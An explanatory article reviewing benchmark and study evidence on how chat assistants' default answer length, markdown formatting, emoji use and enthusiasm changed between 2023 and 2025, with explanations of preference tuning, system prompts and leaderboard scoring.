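# Why chat assistants' answers became longer, more formatted and more enthusiastic, 2023 to 2025

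## What is an assistant's default style, and where is it set?

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies to typed messages with text from a large language model. Assistants that agree on the facts can present them very differently. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a test of needless length called YapBench, prints four models' replies to the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" All four were correct, but three added information the question didn't ask for. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, named Jupiter in a full sentence, introduced "a few key facts", gave four bullet points (size, mass, type of planet and the Great Red Spot) and ended by calling Jupiter the king of the planets. Gemini 3 Pro gave three bullets. Claude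 Sonnet 4.5 answered in prose but added the diameter in miles and kilometres.

An assistant's *default style* is the length, formatting and tone it uses when the user doesn't ask for a particular style. Between 2023 and 2025, many assistants' default replies became longer and more decorated, though not all did, and the change was not steady. Length is the easiest part to measure, in characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Formatting means headers, bullet points, numbered lists and bold type. Tone is the manner of the reply. Lambert (2025) illustrates it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one opens with "You'll be fine" and the warm one with "That sounds really stressful", and both go on to recommend practice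 and rest. Lambert counts emojis as formatting, though an emoji after a compliment surely affects tone more. The parts can change separately, since a reply can be long and plain or short and gushing, so evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

### Training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents and does not yet answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. A base model hardly has a default style, because it hasn't been trained to start or end a reply. It has learned many styles from the web, including markdown.

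Markdown is a set of plain-text marks that software can turn into layout, such as a hash sign for a header, a hyphen for a bullet and double asterisks around a phrase for bold. John Gruber published it in 2004, and GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all adopted it. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Last Fingerprint* that developers draw heavily on such sites for training text, although nobody has published how much of that text is in markdown. Freeburg also had a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, produce ten samples, and counted 28 markdown features in them. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model, which dates from 2024, when the web already held plenty of chatbot output. Still, it suggests that the model had a habit of using markdown before any later training that might strengthen or weaken it.

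Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to answer. The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token objective as before. The standard early recipe comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. This stage clearly affects length. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and then stops. The model also imitates the examples' layout and manner, so a developer who fine-tunes on terse, plain examples should expect a terse, plain assistant.

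An example answer shows the model one acceptable reply. Preference tuning adds information about which of several replies people like better, and in its original form it has three steps. First come the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Next they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. For each pair, training reduces the loss

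$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer the contractor preferred and *y_l* the other one. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival. Nothing in the formula refers to the contractor's reasons. If accurate answers tend to win, accuracy will raise the score, and if answers with bullet points tend to win, so will bullet points.

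The last step is optimisation. The assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the quantity it maximises is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the assistant in training gives to an answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the model gave it before preference tuning began. The second term penalises the assistant for moving away from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the assistant stays to the style of the example answers and the less the reward model's scores can change it. Many developers of open models have since switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains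 the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Lambert reproduces two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it gave much the same information with thirteen list items, bold labels throughout and separate headings for applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that corrects for length. One pair of answers is weak evidence, and preference tuning does not always have this effect, because the style depends on the comparisons rather than the method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on an open collection of human comparisons, reports results for three reward models. Tuning with the English one made answers much longer and added markdown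 of every kind. A baseline reward model had a moderate effect, and tuning with the multilingual one made answers slightly shorter.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and mentions default guidance on formatting. Such a document is evidence of what the developer intends, but a model's actual answers may not match it.

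### The system prompt and the chat window

After training, a developer can still change the style through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page includes the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which covers all three parts of style. In it, Anthropic instructs the model to use the minimum formatting needed for clarity, write reports in prose without bullets, keep answers focused and concise, use a warm tone, and avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one.

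These instructions apply on Claude's website and in its apps, but not when a programmer calls the same model through Anthropic's API, the interface that other software uses to access it. One model therefore has at least two default styles. Borisov and colleagues sent their questions through an API with no system prompt, so their results describe the models themselves, which differ somewhat from the products most people use. Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the Claude product either, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

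An instruction seems to override a model's trained use of markup easily, but it may not override finer habits of prose as easily. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays, with and without a request for flowing prose free of markdown. With the request, eleven dropped headers, bullets and bold entirely, and the twelfth nearly did. The request had less effect on em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words without it and 9.1 with it, and some models kept using them even when told outright not to. Freeburg put the request in the user's message, and a system prompt might work somewhat differently.

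The last step is the chat window, which turns the model's string of characters into formatted text. The model marks a bold word with asterisks, and the window displays it in bold. In a bare terminal, or in a program that passes the text on unchanged, the reader sees the asterisks. OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, from May 2024, handled this with a setting that made markdown and a talkative style the default in interactive use, and minimal formatting with nothing beyond the requested content the default in non-interactive use.

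The window also determines how much of the model's output the user sees. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, write *reasoning text* before they answer, and many products hide, collapse or summarise it. The *visible answer* is the reply without this text. The reasoning can be far longer than the answer, so counting every output token would confuse longer reasoning with longer answers. Borisov and colleagues count only the visible answer wherever a provider reports the reasoning separately.

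### How a pairwise leaderboard turns votes into scores

A pairwise leaderboard ranks models using public votes, the same kind of comparisons that developers collect privately for preference tuning. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from several universities opened in spring 2023 under the name LMSYS. It later became LMArena and then Arena. It had gathered over three million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, appeared in 2025.

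On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any prompt and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote immediately or continue the conversation until one model seems better, and the options are A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a voter who knows the names might vote on reputation. In their data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

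To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each model gets a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. The site fits the scores by logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Earlier versions of the leaderboard used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but the team switched because Bradley–Terry scores are better suited to statistical estimation.

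The σ in the reward model's loss is this same logistic function, but a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, whereas the leaderboard gives a single score to a whole model. Like the reward model, the leaderboard doesn't account for why people preferred an answer. A vote for the more accurate answer counts the same as a vote for the better-looking one, so a model's score mixes the substance of its answers with voters' tastes in style. The score can affect default style only through what developers do with it.

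### Three things that people call drift

The simplest kind of drift occurs when a new model replaces an old one. Developers offer many models as snapshots, dated versions that they do not change. A 2024 ranking in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* lists two snapshots of GPT-4o, one from May 2024 and one from August. Anyone can give both the same prompts and compare the answers while the developer keeps the older one available. The comparison is harder inside an app, because a new model may come with a new system prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, compared the prompts for Fable 5.0 and 5.1 and found changes in the passage on lists and bullets. A user who noticed a difference between the two versions could not tell whether it came from the model or the prompt.

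A product can also change while its name stays the same. Alongside dated snapshots, the LMSYS ranking lists "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI could point at a newer version at any time, so results from different months may describe different models. A company can also change a model's prompt without changing the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two models already in use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Under this passage, Claude need not apologise to a user who is needlessly rude. Anthropic publishes such edits, but a user in the middle of a chat gets no notice of them. Here, *style drift* covers both prompt edits and the replacement of one model by another.

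On a chart of average answer length, a change in the mix of prompts can look the same as a change in style. Suppose an assistant gives 50 words to a factual question and 600 to a request for an essay. If essays rise from 20% of requests to 40%, its average answer grows from 160 words to 270, though its style has not changed. Prompt mixes can be very uneven. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, 45.6% of prompts asked for generated text such as stories, and 12.4% were open questions. The mix is therefore a possible confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect and so can make the two appear linked.

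Votes have the same problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena to study how people's standards change. This is possible because many models there are fixed versions that a changing public judges for months. If such a model starts to win less often, the voters, their prompts or the rival models must have changed. For default style, the usual remedy is to give every model the same fixed set of prompts, but the results may not hold for other prompts. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts that need only a very short answer, and a model that rambles on one of these, such as a question about Jupiter, may still write an essay of sensible length.

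## How much longer did answers get?

OpenAI's models began writing much longer answers in late 2023 and went back to shorter ones in 2025. Records for other developers start later and show no consistent trend, and across all the models in the largest comparison, release date is only weakly related to answer length. The size of the change also depends on the request. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2023, answers to ordinary requests grew by roughly 50 to 80%, while the unneeded text around a one-line command grew more than sevenfold.

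### Questions that need only a few words

The largest comparison is YapBench, the test that includes the question about Jupiter. Borisov and colleagues ran 76 models through it in late 2025, counting some twice because they tested them with and without reasoning. The test has 304 English prompts. Sixty are meaningless or too vague to act on, such as a row of dots, "42" or "it doesn't work", and call for a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify. Another 126, such as "Who wrote 1984?", are factual questions with one short answer. The other 118 ask for a single command or line of code.

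For every prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that they still judged correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. If that shortest answer has *B* characters and the model's answer has *L*, the *excess length* is

$$\max(0,\ L - B)$$

One of their examples is the prompt "Count lines in file.txt". The shortest sufficient answer is the command `wc -l file.txt`, which has 14 characters, so a reply with only the command has an excess of 0. A wordier reply introduces the wc program and its -l option, gives the command, and describes what it will print. Borisov and colleagues give that reply's length as 173 characters and its excess as 159, but the reply they print has 142 characters, an excess of 128. This error is in an illustration and need not affect the results.

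A model's score is the average of its median excess in each of the three categories, so each category counts equally despite the different numbers of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo had medians of 78.5 characters on vague prompts, 63 on facts and 616 on commands, so its score is (78.5 + 63 + 616) / 3 = 252.5. Medians don't show the most extreme answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a median excess of 303 characters on factual questions, but when asked who discovered penicillin, it wrote more than 300 words, covering Fleming's Petri dish, the Oxford team, wartime production and the 1945 Nobel Prize.

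These are the results for OpenAI's main models, in characters of excess length:

| Model | Year | Vague prompts | Facts | Commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 | 168 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
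| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 214 | 44 | 77.5 | 111.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

The average rises almost fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then falls twice, with GPT-4o and GPT-5. By GPT-5.2 it is about a third of its peak, though still nearly four times the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers resampled the prompts to get a 95% interval for each score. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are far apart, and those for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 don't overlap, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either the rise or the later fall. The differences among the three GPT-5 models are small and could be due to chance.

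Most of this rise and fall comes from the commands. Averaging only the other two categories, GPT-4 scores 36, GPT-4.1 scores 88, GPT-5 scores 140.5 and GPT-5.2 scores about 120. By this measure, OpenAI's answers were still getting longer in August 2025 and have shortened only a little since. This is due to the vague prompts, where GPT-5's excess is about three times GPT-4.1's. The newer models mostly stopped adding explanations to commands, but they write more than the older ones when a request is unclear.

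It's debatable whether that second habit is a fault. Given only "42", GPT-5.2 mentioned the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and invited the user to add context if they had meant something else. Gemini 3 Flash also brought up molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson, Lewis Carroll and the ASCII code for an asterisk. YapBench counts nearly all of both replies as excess because a short request for clarification would have been enough, but many users would find GPT-5.2's reply reasonable.

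OpenAI's smaller models followed a different pattern from its large ones. Their scores fell from 183.2 for GPT-4o mini to 75.7 for GPT-4.1 mini, then rose to 250.5 for GPT-5 mini. If a single company policy on length had driven the changes, the scores of the large and small models should have moved together.

The series for Claude and Gemini are much shorter. YapBench has no Claude model older than 3.5 and no Gemini model older than 2.0. Here are the average scores without reasoning switched on, where the researchers tested both settings:

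| Product line | Average excess length, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 3.5: 401.2; 4.5: 333.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 199.7; 4.5: 285 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 97 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 2.0: 227.7; 2.5: 476.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 326.5; 2.5: 210.5; 3: 339.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 539.8; 3: 226 |

Sonnet's answers got longer, while Haiku's got shorter. Much of Sonnet's excess length came from questions asking for a command. Asked for the Git command that displays the state of a project, Sonnet 4.5 gave the two words needed, then explained the output, showed a sample of it and listed several variations. Opus 4.5 scored far lower than either Sonnet or Haiku, but the list includes no older Opus, so it's unclear whether that was a change. At Google, Flash-Lite's score rose and Pro's fell by more than half. The intervals around the Flash scores are too wide to tell whether they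 rose or fell.

Other developers' models don't show a consistent trend either. Meta's Llama models changed little, from 312.8 for Llama 3.3 70B in 2024 to 342.8 and 350.5 for two Llama 4 models in 2025. The GLM models of the Chinese company Z.AI fell over three versions in 2025, from 1,427 for GLM-4.5, the wordiest of all 76 entries, to 930.7 and then to 66.3 for GLM-4.7, the fourth least wordy. A developer can evidently change this behaviour a great deal in a few months.

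Borisov and colleagues also plotted the score against release date for the 57 models whose dates they had. They found a correlation of 0.21 and took it to suggest that needless length tends to increase over time. I would not put that much weight on it, because a correlation of 0.21 means that release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. The usual test of whether such a correlation could be chance gives

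$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.21 \times \sqrt{55}}{\sqrt{1-0.21^2}} \approx 1.6$$

and a *p*-value of about 0.12. If date and length were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, would turn up about one time in eight. Even that is generous, since the test treats the models as independent, and many of them are siblings.

The correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so it can be close to zero if length rose and then fell. The 2023 models on the list are all from OpenAI, so comparing early and late models partly means comparing OpenAI with other developers.

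The test has other limits. Its scores are for models without a system prompt, not for the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. Borisov and colleagues excluded markdown characters from the count, so asterisks and hash signs don't add to a score, but the words in a header do. They considered the questions trivial, so they didn't check whether the answers were correct. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in late 2025, using the snapshots still available then, which may differ from the ones people used in early 2023. The biggest limit is that every prompt calls for a very short answer.

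### Ordinary requests

AlpacaEval is a better guide to everyday answers. This automatic test gives every model the same 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on correcting the test's preference for long answers, lists the average length of many models' outputs as of 19 March 2024. The table doesn't name the unit, but it must be characters, since an average of 2,000 words per answer would be absurd.

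On AlpacaEval, answers from GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot averaged 1,371 characters, and those from its June snapshot averaged 1,140, a drop of 17%. Answers from the first GPT-4 Turbo, from November, averaged 2,049 characters, 49% more than the March snapshot and 80% more than the June one. YapBench and AlpacaEval use different prompts and scoring, yet both show OpenAI's answers growing sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the jump is unlikely to be an oddity of one test. The proportional increases differ because YapBench counts only the text beyond what the request needed, while AlpacaEval counts the whole answer.

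Claude's answers also got longer, though by less. Claude 2, from 2023, averaged 1,069 characters, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024, averaged 1,388 and 1,420, an increase of about 30%. Their answers were still nearly a third shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. Not every company's answers grew. The French company Mistral's Medium model averaged 1,500 characters, and its newer Large model averaged 1,362.

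The longest answers in the table came from open models that outside groups had tuned on preferences. Three of them averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters. Two older open models near the bottom of the table, Falcon 7B and a Pythia model from the Open Assistant project, averaged 478 and 726. These figures don't establish a trend in open models, because the table includes only the fifteen highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard.

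The table ends in March 2024, too early to show whether the later fall in the length of OpenAI's answers extends beyond trivial questions. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) provide a small independent check in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*. They studied whether OpenAI's models give way when a user objects, and also recorded answer lengths. They put two introductory physics questions to each model 40 times through the API, one about the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp and the other about the path of a ball after its string breaks. Both were multiple choice, but the models could explain their choice at any length.

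GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a median answer length of 1,432 characters on the ramp question and 642 on the string question. The medians for o3, a reasoning model released the same month, were 602 and 333. GPT-5, released in August, had medians of 205 and 193 at medium reasoning effort, which were 86% and 70% lower than GPT-4.1's.

Some of that text may have moved into GPT-5's hidden reasoning. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning text, so it has to do its working in the visible answer, whereas GPT-5 can work out the result first and then report it. The study also ran GPT-5 at minimal effort, which allows a rough test of this idea. At that setting, GPT-5 began its visible answer to the ramp question after 0.9 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds at medium effort, which leaves little time for hidden reasoning. Its median answers were still only 385 and 200 characters. Hidden reasoning can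 therefore explain at most a small part of the fall, and the rest is a change in how GPT-5 presents an answer.

After a user's objection, GPT-5's answers lengthened to 425 and 323 characters, while GPT-4.1's exceeded 1,100 on both questions. The smaller models' answers also got shorter, from 801 characters with GPT-4.1 mini to 376 with GPT-5 mini on the ramp question. YapBench found the opposite for the same pair. Two physics questions are too few to show which result is typical, but the conflict shows how much a finding about one model can depend on the prompts.

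*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reply lengths for ordinary chats in 2026. The researchers paid 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing, such as planning a trip or a diet. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the interface hid any reasoning text. The median user message had 13 tokens and the median reply 561, or roughly 400 words. One participant asked what to do in Paris and received an itinerary of about 1,500 words, with sections on etiquette, food and tickets. The participant privately called it almost overwhelming, then asked for the top three things to do.

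At about four characters per token, 561 tokens is about 2,200 characters, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's average on AlpacaEval. This doesn't show that answers have grown since 2023, because the prompts differ and one figure is a median and the other a mean. Jin and colleagues also compare their conversations with two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, while many of the new ones contain between 2,000 and 5,000. But the typical new conversation has eight messages and the typical old one has two, so the new ones would be longer even if each reply were the same length as before.

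### Token counts that include reasoning

The largest increases in length come from usage logs, but these are weak evidence of how much visible answers grew, because they combine longer reasoning, longer prompts and a shift towards programming. OpenRouter is a service that passes programmers' requests on to many different models. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, the average number of tokens that models produced per request almost tripled, "mostly due to reasoning tokens". The average for prompt and output together rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, mainly because of programming, where prompts were three to four times as long as general ones.

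Benchmark records have a similar problem. In 2025 the AI research group Epoch AI published "LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time". Benchmark questions are usually hard problems in mathematics or science, and a model's response can include a lot of reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* separates the length of visible answers from that of reasoning text. Without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for separate reasoning text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the group's benchmarks, so that increase must have been in the visible answer. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. If so, the model may have learned to work through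 problems at greater length even in its ordinary answers. The extra length isn't necessarily waste, since such working can improve the result on a hard problem.

This result, from very hard questions, and YapBench's, from very easy ones, both suggest that the Sonnet line became wordier after version 3.5. Neither shows whether emails, summaries and advice, which fall between those extremes, also got longer.

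More reasoning does not reliably lengthen the visible answer. In YapBench's paired runs, turning reasoning on barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score (97 without, 99.2 with) and raised GPT-5.1's slightly, from 111.8 to 120.8. It tripled the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, from 267.3 to 800.3, and halved that of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 426.2 to 215. Counting reasoning as part of the answer would make DeepSeek's answers appear longer, even though users had less to read.

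### Missing years and developers

OpenAI is the only developer whose models were measured on the same prompts from 2023 to the end of 2025, and those prompts were all trivial questions. For Anthropic, AlpacaEval covers Claude 2 to Claude 3 and YapBench covers Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, but the two sets of results can't be joined, so the change from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 is missing. Google's record is weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It begins with Gemini 2.0, so it omits Bard and the first Gemini models, and it includes no ordinary requests. Meta's record begins with Llama 3.1, so it omits Llama 2.

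Chatbot Arena's public battle logs could fill some of these gaps because they contain full answers, so anyone can count the tokens. But the mix of prompts differs between releases, so a fair comparison over time would need to match similar prompts across them. Feedback Forensics, a toolkit for comparing how models respond, also scores verbosity, but its scores are relative judgements, not measurements of length.

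Answer lengths in the apps are even harder to reconstruct. YapBench doesn't include "chatgpt-4o-latest", which changed over time, and a researcher who queries an old snapshot today gets the model without the system prompt the app used at the time. Only answers that people saved from the apps could show how long they were in, say, the spring of 2024.

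## How did formatting, emojis and enthusiasm change?

Since the end of 2024, formatting has changed differently across the main chat assistants. Claude's answers gained bold type and structure, Gemini's stayed heavily formatted, and ChatGPT's became much more formatted and then much plainer. Compliments and enthusiasm peaked in models from 2025, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then fell most of the way back to GPT-4o's level. Emoji use on ordinary prompts differs too little to show a clear trend, although OpenAI announced an increase and then a decrease in early 2025. The evidence for 2023 and most of 2024 is only scattered.

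### Counting marks and judging tone

A program can count formatting by searching an answer for markdown marks. The result is the same every time, and anyone can check it. But a longer answer has room for more bullets, so the count can change merely because the length did. It's also unclear how to combine the counts of different marks. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown without being told to, describes the simplest method as counting each element and giving it a weight, but any choice of weights is a matter of taste. A count also doesn't show whether readers wanted the formatting.

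Emojis are easy to count too. Enthusiasm is not, because a gushing reply may contain no exclamation mark and no word from a list of praise words. Researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that compares two answers and picks the one with more of a trait. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, a system for finding stylistic differences between models, used two judges, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the researchers treated a choice that depended on the order as a tie. They then measured how well the judges agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

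$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of pairs on which the two agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two model judges agreed reasonably well, but far from perfectly, on which answers had more bold and italics (kappa 0.64) and a more enthusiastic, friendly tone (0.51). They often disagreed about which used more personal pronouns (0.32), which is a reason for caution because a program can count "I", "we" and "you" almost without error. Dunlap and colleagues also report that their inexpensive judges were often wrong, and that LLM judges can favour their own outputs.

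### Scattered evidence from 2023 and 2024

The first ChatGPT's answers were not enthusiastic by human standards. Dunlap and colleagues tested their system against an earlier study in which 200 people compared GPT-3.5's answers with human answers to the same questions. They found ChatGPT's answers longer and better organised, but more formal and less emotional.

Emoji use already depended on the developer in early 2024. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) compared replies from three models on a task where emojis would be unsurprising. GPT-4 and Mistral used none, while Llama 2 used them often.

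Dunlap and colleagues compared Meta's next-generation Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena. They found that Llama used more formatting, bold, italics, examples and humour, and wrote "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. The larger Llama 405B formatted even simple arithmetic. When asked for the difference between two short sums, it put the calculations under headers such as "Step 1" and explained the order of operations, while GPT-4o worked through both in a few lines.

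The best formatting counts from this period are in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and counted the bold phrases, italics, headers, numbered items, bullets and code blocks in each answer. Claude's answers were the plainest, and many had no bold type or headers. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o puts a title in a header and bolds the key point of each numbered item, while Claude uses simple lists.

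These habits were often distinctive enough to identify a model. Sun and colleagues replaced all ordinary text with "xxx", leaving only the markdown, and trained a classifier to identify which of the five models had written each response. It was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the base versions of four open models, accuracy was only 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing, which fits the researchers' view that base models mostly write plain text. The recognisable formatting therefore seems to come largely from later training, though the base models were also given different prompts.

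These studies don't form a time series, because they use different prompts and mostly compare models of about the same age. There appears to be no published count of headers, list items, bold phrases or emojis in answers to the same prompts from successive models through 2023 and 2024. The biggest gap is between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, where answer length jumped but nobody has shown whether formatting did too. Chatbot Arena's public logs could help fill this gap, as they could for length.

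One long record is relevant to warmth, but it covers users' posts, not ChatGPT's answers. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. A warmer default tone could have caused the rise, but so could a more capable model or growing familiarity with the product, and the posts alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

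### How Feedback Forensics scores a model

The evidence is better from late 2024 onward. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families on 500 English prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024. The researchers paired each answer with one from the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Later revisions of the paper include models from 2026.

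An LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) compares each pair of answers on 40 traits, such as "uses more emojis". For each trait, it picks the answer that shows more of it, or neither if the trait doesn't apply. A trait's *relevance* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks an answer. Among those pairs, the researchers calculate kappa from how often the judge picks the tested model's answer, with chance fixed at one half because they shuffle the order of the answers. The final score, *strength*, is kappa times relevance.

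Suppose the trait is bold type, and the judge finds more of it in the new model's answer on 350 prompts, more in GPT-4o's answer on 50, and no difference on 100. The judge finds a difference on 400 of the 500 prompts, so relevance is 0.8. It picks the new model in 350 of those 400 pairs, or 87.5%, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Strength is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

With chance fixed at one half, the formula reduces to something simpler:

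$$\text{strength} = \frac{n_{\text{more}} - n_{\text{less}}}{N}$$

where *n_more* and *n_less* are the numbers of prompts on which the tested model shows more or less of the trait than GPT-4o, and *N* is the number of all prompts. In the example, that is (350 − 50) / 500 = 0.6. Strength is a winning margin, and runs from −1 to 1.

A margin records how often two models differ but not by how much, so one extra bold phrase counts the same as fifty. Once a model uses more bold than GPT-4o on nearly every prompt where bold appears, it can add still more without raising its score. A score of 0 means a model uses a feature about as much as GPT-4o, which already used headers and bold type heavily.

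### Formatting since GPT-4o

These are the strengths for the traits that matter most here. Within each family the oldest model comes first:

| Model | Bold and italics | Structured formatting | Verbosity | Enthusiasm | Compliments | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
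| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.85 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
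| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

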